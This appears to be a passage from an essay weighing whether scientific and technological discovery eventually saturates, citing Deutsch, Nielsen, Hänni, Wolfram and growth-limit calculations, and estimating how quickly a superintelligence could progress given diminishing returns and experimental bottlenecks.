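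Epoch AI's other example is Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer, whose plan for communications satellites was about 19 years ahead of the engineers. A satellite at the right height above the equator circles the Earth once a day and so appears to stay still. Clarke calculated that three of them could relay radio, television and telephone signals almost everywhere. However, he pictured them as space stations with living quarters for a crew. He predicted the capability but not the small, reliable electronics that made the crew unnecessary.

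The method's failure rate is hard to know. Epoch AI admits that it selected successes to make a point, and that the record might look much worse if it included every failed attempt. People remember Tsiolkovsky because he was right, and they have probably forgotten anyone who published a careful design for an impossible machine in 1903.

We may learn little about what is possible even from a famous design that nobody has built. Drexler worked out in detail how machines might build things by placing molecules one at a time, but according to Bostrom, this theoretical work had not produced a consensus on whether such machines were feasible. The factories Drexler described remain unbuilt. They may be impossible, or they may need more time and money than anyone has spent on them, and anyone compiling a list of failures would have to distinguish between the two.

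Exploratory engineering can show that mature technology will include at least certain devices, but it can't show that there will be no others. Tsiolkovsky's equation, for example, doesn't predict what people might do once they reach orbit.

Knowing how well one design performs is much more informative when we also know the upper limit on performance. Consider a Dyson swarm, a very large group of collectors around a star that capture most of its light. No swarm can capture more than all of the light, so if an engineer showed that one design would capture 90 percent, no later discovery could increase the amount captured by more than about 11 percent. We would then have a close estimate of how well the best possible swarm performs, even if we knew almost nothing about its design. This is the most convincing way to argue that technology will saturate, because it doesn't require anyone to list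 all future inventions.

But how close a technology is to its limit depends on what we measure. Over its whole life, the Sun will turn less than 0.1 percent of its mass into light, so even a perfect Dyson swarm would leave more than 99.9 percent of the energy in that mass unused. Sandberg suggests that a civilization could get energy from matter spiraling into black holes, which can in theory release up to about 40 percent of the energy in the matter's mass. A machine that knew only about Dyson swarms would be close to the limit for collecting starlight but would get hundreds of times less energy than it could from the same star.

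### Growth can't continue at this rate

The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017), calculates that a world economy doubling about every fifteen years would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. Our galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky gives a more cautious version. He assumes growth of 2 percent a year, which doubles the economy about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. He estimates that the galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to sustain several economies the size of today's world economy.

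Similar calculations for computing and energy give even earlier dates. Lloyd estimated around 2000 that computers were about forty orders of magnitude short of his one-kilogram limit, a gap that would close in 250 years if they kept doubling in power every two years. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found that even a civilization spreading at the speed of light couldn't keep up that kind of growth in computing for more than 600 years. Another physicist, Tom Murphy, made a similar calculation for growth in energy use.

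| What grows | Assumed growth | When it reaches the limit | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of a one-kilogram computer | Doubles every 2 years | It uses all the energy in its mass | 250 |
| Total computing | The same trend | It uses everything a civilization could ever reach | At most 600 |
| Energy use | 2.3% a year | It equals the Sun's entire output | About 1,350 |
| Energy use | 2.3% a year | It equals the output of every star in the galaxy | 2,500 |
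| Economic output | 2% a year | Each atom in the galaxy supports several of today's world economies | 8,200 |

Faster growth would bring the end closer. Karnofsky calculates that an economy that doubled every year would reach the same sort of limit in about 250 years, and one that doubled every month in about 20. If AI greatly accelerates growth, the period of rapid growth has to be short.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, objected that people pay for value, not atoms. On Econlib (2009), he asked why growth couldn't continue forever inside simulations, where everyone could preside over a private utopia. Hanson responded with his count of atoms. In another Econlib post (2009), Caplan imagined a universe containing one person and one very good virtual reality machine, in which whatever the person thinks happens. He asked why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living is infinitely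 greater than ours.

One reason is that having every wish come true need not be infinitely valuable. Jordan Amdahl, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that if people satisfy their most important wishes first, each further wish adds less value, and the total might or might not have a limit. As with the discoveries worth 1/n and 1/n², whether it does depends on how fast the additions shrink.

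In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky answers by asking how good life would have to be for growth to continue. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then imagines as many people as there are atoms in the galaxy, each living a year in which every second is that good. Growth of 2 percent a year would reach this level in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those people would need a year 20 billion times better. He grants that this doesn't prove that growth must stop, and says he never meant it to.

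The argument is convincing when applied to growth at a constant percentage. Anyone who expects 2 percent growth to last ten thousand years has to believe something very strange about value, and a trend only a couple of centuries old is a poor reason to believe it.

It tells us much less about discovery. Suppose the economy grows each year by 2 percent of today's output, rather than 2 percent of that year's output. After 8,200 years it would be 165 times as large as today, and its annual growth rate would have fallen to about 0.01 percent. An economist would call that stagnation, but output would still be rising by the same amount every year. Output would take about 5 × 10⁷¹ years to grow by a factor of 10⁷⁰, and discoveries could continue throughout that time.

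The number of atoms is also a poor guide to how much there is to discover, since even a short protein has more possible sequences than the galaxy has atoms. When Hanson claimed that we will eventually learn "everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms", a commenter on his blog, Overcoming Bias, replied that we can't infer from a limit on material whether we could know every useful arrangement of it. Another commenter objected that most possible arrangements are worthless. Both are right, but neither point establishes how many good arrangements there are.

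In a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, reprinted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, Hanson expects useful physical improvements to become astronomically rarer, and improvements in designs for social life, art and entertainment to do the same, perhaps a bit later. He doesn't claim that the search will finish, and writes that "an effectively infinite space of possible designs would remain to be searched". The slowdown he expects would be saturation, but his confidence in it rests on a judgment about diminishing returns, which doesn't follow from the atom count.

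Karnofsky's picture of how a galaxy could become extremely valuable is close to the tiling scenario. He thinks the most natural route would be to discover the basic principles of what we value and how to arrange matter to get the most of it, then arrange the galaxy accordingly and quickly approach the limit on its value. This assumes that such principles exist and that someone could finish learning them, which people who believe in open-ended discovery dispute.

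### Is physics nearly complete?

The claim that fundamental physics will soon be finished has some distinguished supporters. In lectures he gave in 1964, the physicist Richard Feynman compared discovering the fundamental laws to discovering America, which people can do only once. He expected that either physicists would learn all the laws, or experiments would become so difficult and expensive that discoveries would come ever more slowly and be ever less interesting.

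The science journalist John Horgan went further in *The End of Science* (1996), arguing that the greatest discoveries, such as evolution, the structure of DNA, relativity and quantum mechanics, were already behind us. He expected what remained to be mostly details, applications and untestable speculation. Sean Carroll claims only that we know the physical laws behind everyday life.

Critics of these arguments like to quote Albert Michelson, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize. In an 1894 speech, he said that physicists had probably established most of the great underlying principles firmly, and that the remaining work would chiefly be to apply them rigorously. He repeated another physicist's remark that future truths would be found in the sixth decimal place. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and radioactivity, the electron, quantum theory and relativity all followed by 1905.

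Michelson had hedged, adding that it is never safe to say that physics has no more marvels in store. Still, his forecast failed badly, which shows that an expert's feeling that a subject is almost complete is weak evidence that it is. He had more reason than most to doubt that physics was almost complete, because in 1887 he and Edward Morley had looked for the medium that was supposed to carry light waves and failed to detect it. That result made sense only after relativity.

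The failure doesn't show that such forecasts will always fail. If the list of fundamental laws is finite, announcements that it is complete will be wrong until the last law is found, and eventually one will be right. We should expect a run of failed announcements whether the list is finite or infinite. Such a run is a reason to doubt the next announcement, but it doesn't show that discovery has no end.

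Physics today also differs from physics in 1894. In Michelson's time, physicists couldn't explain ordinary things, such as why the Sun had shone for so long or why each element gives off its own particular colors of light. Today's main puzzles, such as dark matter and how gravity works at the smallest scales, concern conditions far from daily life. The theory of known particles took its present form in the 1970s and has needed few changes since, apart from allowing for the tiny masses of neutrinos. That record supports Carroll's limited claim fairly well. It gives less support to the idea that physics as a whole is nearly finished, because we would expect much the same record under Feynman's second ending, in which the experiments become too difficult.

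Michelson's mistake matters most for the physical ceilings. A list of them drawn up in 1894 could have included Carnot's limit on heat engines, which still stands. The limits set by the speed of light and by the energy in matter came with relativity, and Landauer's came decades later. Hydrogen would have been the best fuel known by weight, releasing about 1.4 × 10⁸ joules per kilogram when burned, but the energy in a kilogram of matter is more than 600 million times greater. Relativity raised the ceiling on energy and put a ceiling on speed, where Newton's physics had none. A future theory could also move today's ceilings in either direction, though it would have to agree with present physics wherever experiments have tested it.

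## Arguments that discovery never ends

### New problems without end

Michelson's failed forecast also supports the opposite case. The physicist David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, discusses it in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) alongside Malthus's prediction that population would outgrow the food supply. Deutsch thinks both men believed their predictions were sober but overlooked a simple fact, that "we do not yet know what we have not yet discovered". Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* includes the passage among its extracts.

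In a passage that The Marginalian (2011) reproduces, Deutsch argues that progress is unbounded and need not end in catastrophe or in some kind of completion. He starts from fallibilism, the view that nothing can certify an idea as true, or even as probable. If so, we should expect our best theories to contain mistakes. We notice a mistake when two theories contradict each other, because reality contains no contradictions. Someone then has to guess a better explanation and test it against its rivals. The new explanation will also contain mistakes, which will lead to new problems.

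On this account, only a law of physics could stop discovery, and Deutsch doesn't believe there is such a law. He wrote in *What Are You Optimistic About?* (2007) that the laws of physics contain no "anthropocentric spite" that would stop human improvement at some point.

Deutsch illustrates endless progress with a hotel that has infinitely many rooms, numbered from 1 upward. Every room has a finite number of rooms before it and infinitely many after it, so every room is near the beginning. He thinks the same is true of knowledge, and writes that "we are only just scratching the surface, and shall never be doing anything else".

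Deutsch also holds that anything the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. He argues that if physics allowed some transformation but no possible knowledge could bring it about, that failure would be a regularity in nature. Regularities have explanations, and the explanation of this one would itself be a law of nature, so the laws would forbid the transformation after all. *Constructor Theory* (Deutsch 2012) proposes to rebuild fundamental physics on the same distinction, with each theory stating which transformations can be caused and which can't, instead of predicting what will happen from a starting point.

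Deutsch's claim sounds like Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, since both hold that the laws of physics determine what technology can do. But Bostrom predicts that people who keep researching will obtain every important basic capability, while Deutsch says only that they could do anything the laws of physics permit if they knew how. A lock that opens only to a single 1,000-bit number illustrates the difference. Opening it is achievable in Deutsch's sense, because no law of nature stops someone who knows the number, but people searching for the number might not find it before the stars burn out.

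Bostrom and Deutsch also disagree about how much there is to achieve. Bostrom compares it to a box of sand with a finite volume, and Deutsch to a hotel with infinitely many rooms. Deutsch's comparison is no better evidence than Bostrom's, because Deutsch simply assumes that the hotel is infinite.

Deutsch's argument that discovery never ends rests on fallibilism, which doesn't fully support it. We may never be sure that a theory is final, but it could still be exactly right. And if every theory does contain mistakes, correcting them may matter less and less. Einstein's theory of gravity corrected Newton's, but it changes the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface by less than one part in a billion, which is too little to matter when building a bridge. Relativity does matter for satellite navigation, because it makes the clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks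 on the ground, and light travels 11 kilometers in that time. Fallibilism gives us reason to expect more corrections, but we can't infer from it how many will matter to anything we want to build.

Horgan, who announced the end of science in 1996, calls Deutsch's hope delusional in the *Scientific American* article "Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?" He cites the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who wrote that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch compares this idea to believing in the supernatural. Horgan answers that natural selection designed us to reproduce, so it would be odd if our brains could understand everything.

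This is a serious objection to endless discovery by humans, but a superintelligence would not share the limits of the human brain. If it had limits of its own, its research would stop with a great deal still unknown, but it could begin tiling anyway. A builder can use a theory that nobody understands, as long as it predicts correctly. Horgan himself grants that quantum theory has led to lasers and semiconductors, even though he thinks most physicists don't understand it.

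A better objection comes from an exception that Deutsch allows. He told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that only the laws of physics could permanently block new knowledge. They may well do so, because a finite amount of matter allows only finitely many different thoughts. If Deutsch is right about everything else, though, a civilization's explanations, including its account of the fundamental laws, would still be open to improvement when it reached that limit.

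### A theory of everything as a starting point

Nielsen argues that even if physicists find a theory of everything, most of the work of discovery will still lie ahead. His main evidence is the late arrival of public-key cryptography and the growing list of phases of matter. He thinks people have barely started on either subject, or on many others. Since ideas can also combine in a vast number of ways, he expects most of the tech tree, the branching set of possible technologies, to stay unexplored forever.

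On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Nielsen gives another example from his own field, quantum computing. By the 1950s John von Neumann had done pioneering work on computing and written an important book on quantum mechanics. Nielsen believes that von Neumann, or any of several other people, could have invented quantum computing then. The founding papers, by Feynman and Deutsch, came out in 1982 and 1985. By that time personal computers had made many more people interested in computation, and physicists had learned to trap single ions. If Nielsen is right, some of the best minds in the world could have had the idea about thirty years earlier.

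Patel objected, citing a course he had taken on computational complexity, which classifies problems by how much computing they require. It seemed to him that researchers in the field had made the groundbreaking discoveries and were now filling in a taxonomy. He also asked whether there could be infinitely many principles as deep as Noether's theorem, which links every continuous symmetry in physics to a quantity that never changes, such as energy. Nielsen replied that he didn't know: "all I have here is speculation and instinct".

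Nielsen's instinct is reasonable, but his examples can't show whether discovery ever ends. Computer science is about ninety years old, and people would keep finding deep ideas in a field that young whether it had a thousand of them in total or infinitely many. Nielsen also grants that research seems to have diminishing returns, though he isn't sure they are unavoidable.

Different branches of the tree may also lead to the same capabilities. Nielsen wonders how many intelligent species write numbers in something like our decimal system, and whether we have missed a much better one. A different notation might well make arithmetic easier. But Deutsch points out that ten digits, plus the rule that a digit's value depends on its position, are enough to write any whole number, so no later notation can express more of them. Similarly, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another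 computer can run, given enough time and memory. A quantum computer would solve some problems far faster, but it can't solve any that an ordinary computer couldn't eventually solve.

However, greater speed can amount to a new capability. A large quantum computer could break widely used forms of encryption that an ordinary computer would need longer than the age of the universe to break. Patel suggested that the known uses of quantum computers were rather narrow. Nielsen answered that people had thought about them for only about forty years, and without machines to experiment on.

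Nielsen's argument is therefore strongest for principles and designs. If it is right, no civilization will ever discover all of either. It doesn't give much reason to expect an endless supply of basic capabilities, since many unexplored branches could be different ways of doing the same things.

### Mathematics, thinking and technology

Hänni argued in 2025 that mathematics, thinking and technology are either all finite or all infinite, reasoning from each to the next in a loop. He weights discoveries by importance, so a pursuit with only trivia left doesn't count as infinite.

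1. If mathematics is infinite, so is the question of how to do mathematics. Mathematicians study vector spaces and also think with them, so an endless supply of mathematics to understand is an endless supply of tools for doing mathematics.
2. If the question of how to do mathematics is infinite, so is the question of how to think. Mathematicians don't use a special kind of thought, and it would be bizarre if getting better at thinking in general were infinitely easier than getting better at mathematics.
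3. If the question of how to think is infinite, so is technology. Words, writing and textbooks are tools for thinking, so working out how to think includes working out which tools of this sort to invent.
4. If technology is infinite, so is mathematics. Technologies resemble mathematical objects and rely on mathematical ideas everywhere, and mathematics is itself a technology for thinking.

The fourth step is the weakest, because an infinite whole can have finite parts. Hänni relies on the rule that any fairly large part of an infinite pursuit is also infinite. That works only if mathematics keeps a substantial share of technology's value forever. Suppose every new technology is worth 1, but mathematics contributes only 1/n² of the value of the nth. The total value of technology then grows without limit, while the total contribution of mathematics never exceeds 1.645. Technology could be endless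 for some other reason, since Hänni's list of infinite pursuits also includes writing novels, hip-hop and cooking mushroom pies.

The argument against the tiling scenario doesn't need the fourth step, since the first three already lead from endless mathematics to endless technology. It does depend on mathematics being endless, which Hänni admits he asserts without much justification. He appeals mainly to the sense that mathematicians have far more left to understand than they have understood, and suggests that doubters consider how mathematics looked in 1900. If "infinite" seems too strong, he is willing to say "practically infinite", meaning that more would always remain than anyone could ever do in this universe. This weaker claim would count against the tiling scenario just as much.

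One reader also challenged the first step, objecting that a fixed and fairly simple learning method might discover endless mathematics. The human genome seems to build such a method into the brain, and no mathematics is obviously beyond us forever. The reader added that a better method might not be worth finding. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, became far better than any human even though nobody found the best possible settings for it. Ideal settings might have saved some hours of training.

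Hänni had anticipated part of this. He expects any system that gets far in mathematics to keep reinventing its own ways of thinking, and he would not call such a system fixed, though he concedes that this needs a more precise definition. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the method. Human brains have changed little since Euclid, while the ideas mathematicians think with have changed enormously. That is some evidence that one kind of hardware can support a very long run of discovery. It isn't conclusive, because mathematicians now also use paper, libraries and computers, and would get less far without them.

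Hänni thinks finding the fundamental laws of physics is probably a finite task. He still counts physics as infinite, because physicists also study things people make, such as lasers and electric circuits, and people keep inventing new kinds.

### Gödel's theorems

In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and a computer could list the axioms, then there is some statement about whole numbers that they can neither prove nor disprove. Mathematicians can add that statement as a new axiom, but the enlarged set will leave other statements undecided, and so on forever. Gödel's theorems might therefore seem to supply the proof that Hänni lacks.

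Freeman Dyson argued in *The New York Review of Books* in 2004 that physics, like mathematics, must be inexhaustible, because any finite set of physical laws would include arithmetic and Gödel's incompleteness theorem would therefore apply to it. Stephen Hawking had made a different argument in a 2002 lecture, "Gödel and the End of Physics". He reasoned that physicists and their theories are part of the universe they describe, so a complete theory would have to refer to itself, as statements in Gödel's proof do. Hawking had once hoped for an ultimate theory, but he said he had changed his mind and was glad that the search would never end.

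The logician Solomon Feferman replied to Dyson that the undecided statement would be about arithmetic. The laws of physics could leave it open and still be complete as laws of physics.

The Game of Life shows how it is possible to know all the laws of a universe and never run out of questions about their consequences. It is a grid of cells, each on or off, and a short rule determines what each cell does next by counting how many of its neighbors are on. There is no deeper law to find, yet mathematicians have proved that no general method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

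Most engineering questions are also bounded, unlike Gödel's. An engineer wants to know whether a bridge will carry a certain load for a hundred years, and a sufficiently detailed simulation could settle that. The simulation might need too much computing power to run, but Gödel's theorems don't rule it out.

Some questions in physics are undecidable. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no general method can work out from the forces between a material's particles whether the material has a spectral gap, meaning a minimum energy needed to disturb it from its lowest-energy state. But their proof concerns an infinitely large material, and for any finite piece a long enough calculation gives the answer.

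Hänni's argument depends on important mathematics being endless, which Gödel's theorems don't establish. They show that there will always be more truths to prove, but not that those truths will be worth proving. The standard axioms of mathematics can't settle the continuum hypothesis, a famous question about the sizes of infinite sets, and no known device depends on the answer.

### Systems with no shortcut

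In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that no AI will ever completely solve science. Some systems, he says, are computationally irreducible, which means the only way to find out what they will do is to go through every step. He treats everything that happens as a computation, and proposes that the computations in nature, in our brains and in any AI are at most equally sophisticated. He calls this principle a sharpening of Gödel's theorem. If it holds, no mind can reliably get ahead of the systems it studies.

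His best-known example is rule 30, which he found in the early 1980s by running every rule of a certain simple type on a computer. It acts on a row of black and white cells, and each cell's next color depends on its present color and those of its two neighbors. If the row starts with a single black cell, that cell's colors over time look random. Nobody has found a way to compute its billionth color that is much faster than running the rule step by step.

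Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, either. Computer scientists have proved that some problems need a minimum amount of computing, so irreducibility in a general sense is real. But those proofs don't show how common it is among the systems that matter to us, and Wolfram's claim that it is everywhere is a conjecture.

Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts. He trained one with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of a system like rule 30, then had it predict the next 64 steps. It predicted simple behavior well but got only the rough outline of complicated behavior. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, since the network was tiny and its training covered a small fraction of the possible starting rows.

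Wolfram believes that irreducibility doesn't make science hopeless, because every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects of its behavior that someone can predict with limited effort. Scientists work in these pockets, and he expects them to keep finding new ones forever. His own searches turned up things he says he could never have constructed, such as the shortest possible axiom for basic logic, which has six operations where the previous record had nine. But finding the shortest possible axiom ended that particular search.

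Wolfram himself raises the strongest reply to the argument, which is that people might care only about things they can predict. Much of technology consists of such things, because engineers avoid designs whose behavior they can't foresee. He answers that we often have no choice, because we have to answer difficult questions about nature. That is true of doctors and weather forecasters, but it would become less true of a machine that was dismantling nature. A superintelligence that wanted a planet for its iron would not need to forecast the planet's weather, which would end once the planet was dismantled. It could then choose to build something predictable in the planet's place.

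So irreducibility guarantees endless facts about how particular systems turn out. Some would matter even to a machine of this kind, such as how a star behaves while the machine takes it apart. The machine could learn these by running the process, which takes time and energy but leaves none of them permanently unknowable.

### What counts as open-ended

People have meant different things by "endless". Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind formally define open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They borrow from Deutsch the idea that an advanced AI would have to create and criticize its own explanations.

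Their definition involves a system that produces a series of artifacts, which can be anything from aircraft designs to strategies for a game, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- It is novel. For every t and every T after t, there is a still later artifact T′ for which L(t, T′) > L(t, T). Whatever the observer has seen so far, harder surprises are coming.
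- It is learnable. If t < t′ < T, then L(t′, T) < L(t, T). Seeing more of the series always helps the observer predict the rest.

A television showing random static is learnable but not novel, because a viewer soon knows all there is to know about static. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it becomes novel but can't be learned, since past channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

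Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs is open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from it, or for an alien with vast knowledge of flight, who finds nothing new in it. The answer can also change over time. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, which kept surprising observers for about a month before the novelty leveled off. They call such a system finitely open-ended.

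"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" claims that any such intelligence must be open-ended, because it would by definition do a wide range of tasks better than any human, and people reach new abilities by open-ended invention. This is plausible as an account of how a machine becomes superhuman, but it doesn't follow that the machine must stay open-ended afterward. A month or a century of open-endedness might be enough to get it there. It could also keep surprising people long after its own work had stopped surprising it. The paper also notes that a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from it, so a sufficiently advanced superintelligence might not meet the definition because it was too far ahead of us.

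The definition also sets no minimum on how surprising the artifacts have to be, since dividing every prediction error by a billion would leave both conditions satisfied. A factory whose paperclips differed by less than the width of an atom, in patterns that became ever harder to predict, could count as open-ended forever. Hughes and colleagues sensibly let the observer decide which features are interesting enough to predict, but this means we can't use the definition to determine whether endless novelty would be worth anything to the machine producing it.

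### Endless discovery and simple goals

None of these arguments rules out saturation. Each needs a further premise to show that endless discovery would make a lasting difference to a machine that only wants paperclips.

| Argument | What never runs out, if it is right | What would also have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsch's | Mistakes in our explanations | Correcting them keeps revealing ways to get much more matter or energy |
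| Nielsen's | Principles and designs | New ones keep making probes or factories much better |
| Hänni's | Mathematics, ways of thinking, technologies | Better thinking keeps raising paperclip output substantially |
| Gödel's theorems | Statements the axioms can't settle | The best way to make paperclips depends on them |
| Wolfram's | Outcomes that nobody can predict without running the process | The machine can't switch to a more predictable process |

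The conditions in the last column might hold for a while, but they are unlikely to hold forever, because a given mass of metal can make only a limited number of paperclips.

Deutsch's claim that problems never end also depends partly on who has the problems. When Horgan asked him to describe his utopia, he said that the world would never be perfected, even after people had eliminated everything they now consider a problem, and that we would never be satisfied. A machine with a fixed goal, such as making paperclips, would not find new things to want as people do when they solve their old problems, so its only problems would be obstacles to that goal.

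Hänni considers it "profoundly weird" to expect a mind to think for a period and then tile the universe with some structure. He argues that there will always be better ways to think, and that thinking will be a large part of what most advanced minds do and enjoy, so they won't stop when they start building. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who wants only to turn most of the galaxy's planets into diamond, builds fairly stupid probes to do it, and has no further use for intelligence. He thinks such values would be strange and unlikely, and that almost any others would lead a mind to keep improving itself.

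One of his examples suggests that the exception could be larger than that. He imagines someone who wakes every morning in a locked room containing only a button, and who gets one unit of value for each day she presses it. She will never run out of days to press it, yet Hänni doesn't want to call this an infinite pursuit, because it involves so little that is new. Making paperclips is a similar goal, except that the room stops her from doing anything clever about the button, while a machine loose in the universe could use a great deal of science to secure more metal. How long further science would keep helping it do so depends on physics and engineering, and can't be inferred from the endlessness of mathematics.

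A superintelligence might never stop doing research, because it couldn't be certain that nothing useful remained to be discovered. Suppose it controls a galaxy of 100 billion stars and estimates a one-in-a-million chance that more research would double its output. It should be willing to devote up to a millionth of its resources, or about 100,000 stars, to research. It could turn the rest of the galaxy into paperclips while discovery continued for as long as those stars lasted.

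## How fast a superintelligence could work through science

Even if useful discovery eventually runs out, the tiling scenario requires that it run out before the probes leave. People who expect rapid progress once AI takes over research disagree about how rapid it would be.

### A year or two, or a century in a decade

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, makes one of the boldest claims about speed. In a passage quoted by Epoch AI, she expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent things far faster than people could, including their own more powerful successors. She thinks that after a year or two of this, they would likely have technologies like "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology".

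Forethought forecasts slower progress, a century's worth in a decade, and gives a more detailed argument. Using early 2025 figures, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while the research effort that AI systems could supply grows at least 25-fold. AI's growth is so much faster because each year companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running AI, and better software gets about ten times as much work out of the same hardware. AI starts from a low base, but once it contributes as much as human researchers do, total research effort will grow almost as fast as AI's contribution.

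Forethought illustrates the result by imagining the years since 1925 at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project would have taken three months from launch to the bombing of Hiroshima, and people would have walked on the Moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific.

Both forecasts fall short of finishing science. Cotra names only two technologies, and in Forethought's forecast the decade would end with roughly what people would otherwise have known in 2125.

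### When ideas get harder to find

Economists describe the pace of discovery with an idea-production equation. In the simplest version, the level of technology, A, grows each year by a percentage equal to α × S, where S is the amount of research effort, such as the number of scientists, and α is research productivity. If α were constant, a fixed number of scientists could improve technology by the same percentage every year forever.

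In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested whether research productivity, α, is constant and found it falling almost everywhere they looked. Chipmakers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5 percent a year, and research productivity also fell at more than 85 percent of the firms in their sample. Technology kept improving because companies and governments kept hiring more researchers.

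Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a percentage improvement, so a laboratory that makes as many discoveries as ever will seem less productive if each one improves a larger total by a smaller percentage. They acknowledge this and say that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their results show diminishing returns, but not that anything is about to run out.

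A common version of the equation includes the diminishing returns:

growth rate of A = S^λ / A^β

If β is greater than zero, progress gets harder as technology advances, an effect economists call "fishing out". If λ is less than one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

This equation explains why, in Forethought's argument, research effort would have to rise about 600-fold to make a century of progress in a decade, although the pace of progress rises only tenfold. Under the equation, steady progress requires steadily growing effort. If effort grows 4 percent a year, it increases 50-fold over a normal century of progress. Fitting the same progress into ten years takes a larger increase because researchers spend less time at each level of effort.

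We can use the equation to estimate the effect of even larger increases. Suppose effort has been growing at rate n = 0.04 and then rises by a factor of X over ten years, so that its new growth rate is m = ln(X)/10. We set λ to 1, which ignores duplicated work. Those ten years then produce as much progress as ln(1 + (n/m)(X − 1))/n years at the old pace, whatever the value of β.

| Increase in research effort over ten years | Progress in those years, at the old pace |
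|---|---|
| 600-fold | About 90 years |
| 10 million-fold | About 310 years |
| 100 trillion-fold | About 700 years |

The second row is Forethought's conservative scenario, for which Forethought gives a similar figure of over three hundred years. The third is its aggressive scenario, in which AI also speeds up its own improvement. Effort in that row is ten million times greater than in the row above, but progress little more than doubles. If effort then stayed at its new level, the next decade would add about 90 years' worth of progress and the decade after that about 17.

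Whether a superintelligence could finish science quickly depends heavily on how much is left. If people would need two hundred years at the present pace, as Patel once assumed, a superintelligence would finish within a decade even in the conservative scenario. If people would need ten thousand years, finishing in a decade would take more than 10¹⁷⁰ times today's research effort, far more than even Lloyd's cosmic computer could provide. If the equation held at such extremes, a superintelligence would either finish science in its first burst of research or never finish it.

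But there is little reason to trust the equation that far. Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide data cover a 23-fold increase in research effort, and the third row of the table assumes an increase trillions of times larger. The equation also treats a superintelligence as a very large number of ordinary researchers. One brilliant mind may see things that no number of ordinary researchers would, in which case the table would understate its progress.

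### Do new fields reset the clock?

Nielsen's image of a dessert table that someone keeps restocking is a reply to Bloom and colleagues. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he objects that each of their examples is narrow, covering one product and one measure of it, such as the number of transistors on a chip. They therefore miss graphics processors, which made it possible to run a great many calculations side by side. When a new field opens, he says, 21-year-olds can make major breakthroughs without first spending 25 years learning what everyone else has done.

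Figures for the whole American economy count against this objection, which Bloom and colleagues anticipated. Even if each technology soon hits diminishing returns, they write, research as a whole could stay as productive as ever because people keep inventing new ones, from steam power to gene editing. But since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold while productivity growth has fallen by nearly half, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Computing and biotechnology both arrived during those years and did not reverse the trend.

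Nielsen's claim that the supply of discoveries gets replenished is still partly right. Economic productivity is a crude measure of discovery, since a new understanding of black holes adds nothing to it. The data also begin in the 1930s, so they don't cover the largest change he mentions. Progress was slow and irregular until about 1700, then sped up enormously once people had better ideas about how to do science and institutions to support it. We can't estimate how often such changes happen from data that start so late.

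He also suggests that research may have diminishing returns partly because the minds doing it have hardly changed. AI would change that. If he is right, the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured comes partly from relying on human minds, and we shouldn't assume a machine would show the same decline.

New fields can also get expensive quickly. Patel pointed out that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, revived only about fifteen years ago, and that staying at the frontier already costs billions of dollars.

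### Waiting for experiments

Faster thinking doesn't make an experiment run faster. Suppose a project takes ten years, eight of thinking and two of experiments that can't be sped up. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster gets through the eight years of thinking in three days but still waits two years for the experiments, so the project goes about 5 times faster. If experiments take only 1 percent of the ten years, the project takes about 40 days, or about 91 times faster.

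If a share s of a project's time is fixed and the rest speeds up by a factor of k, the project runs 1/(s + (1 − s)/k) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied the same reasoning to computer programs in 1967.

| Share of time that is fixed | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 5 times |
| 1% | 91 times | 100 times |
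| 0.1% | 500 times | 999 times |

In the top row, making the mind another thousand times faster saves almost no time. Once thinking is fast enough, a project's length depends on how much waiting it involves.

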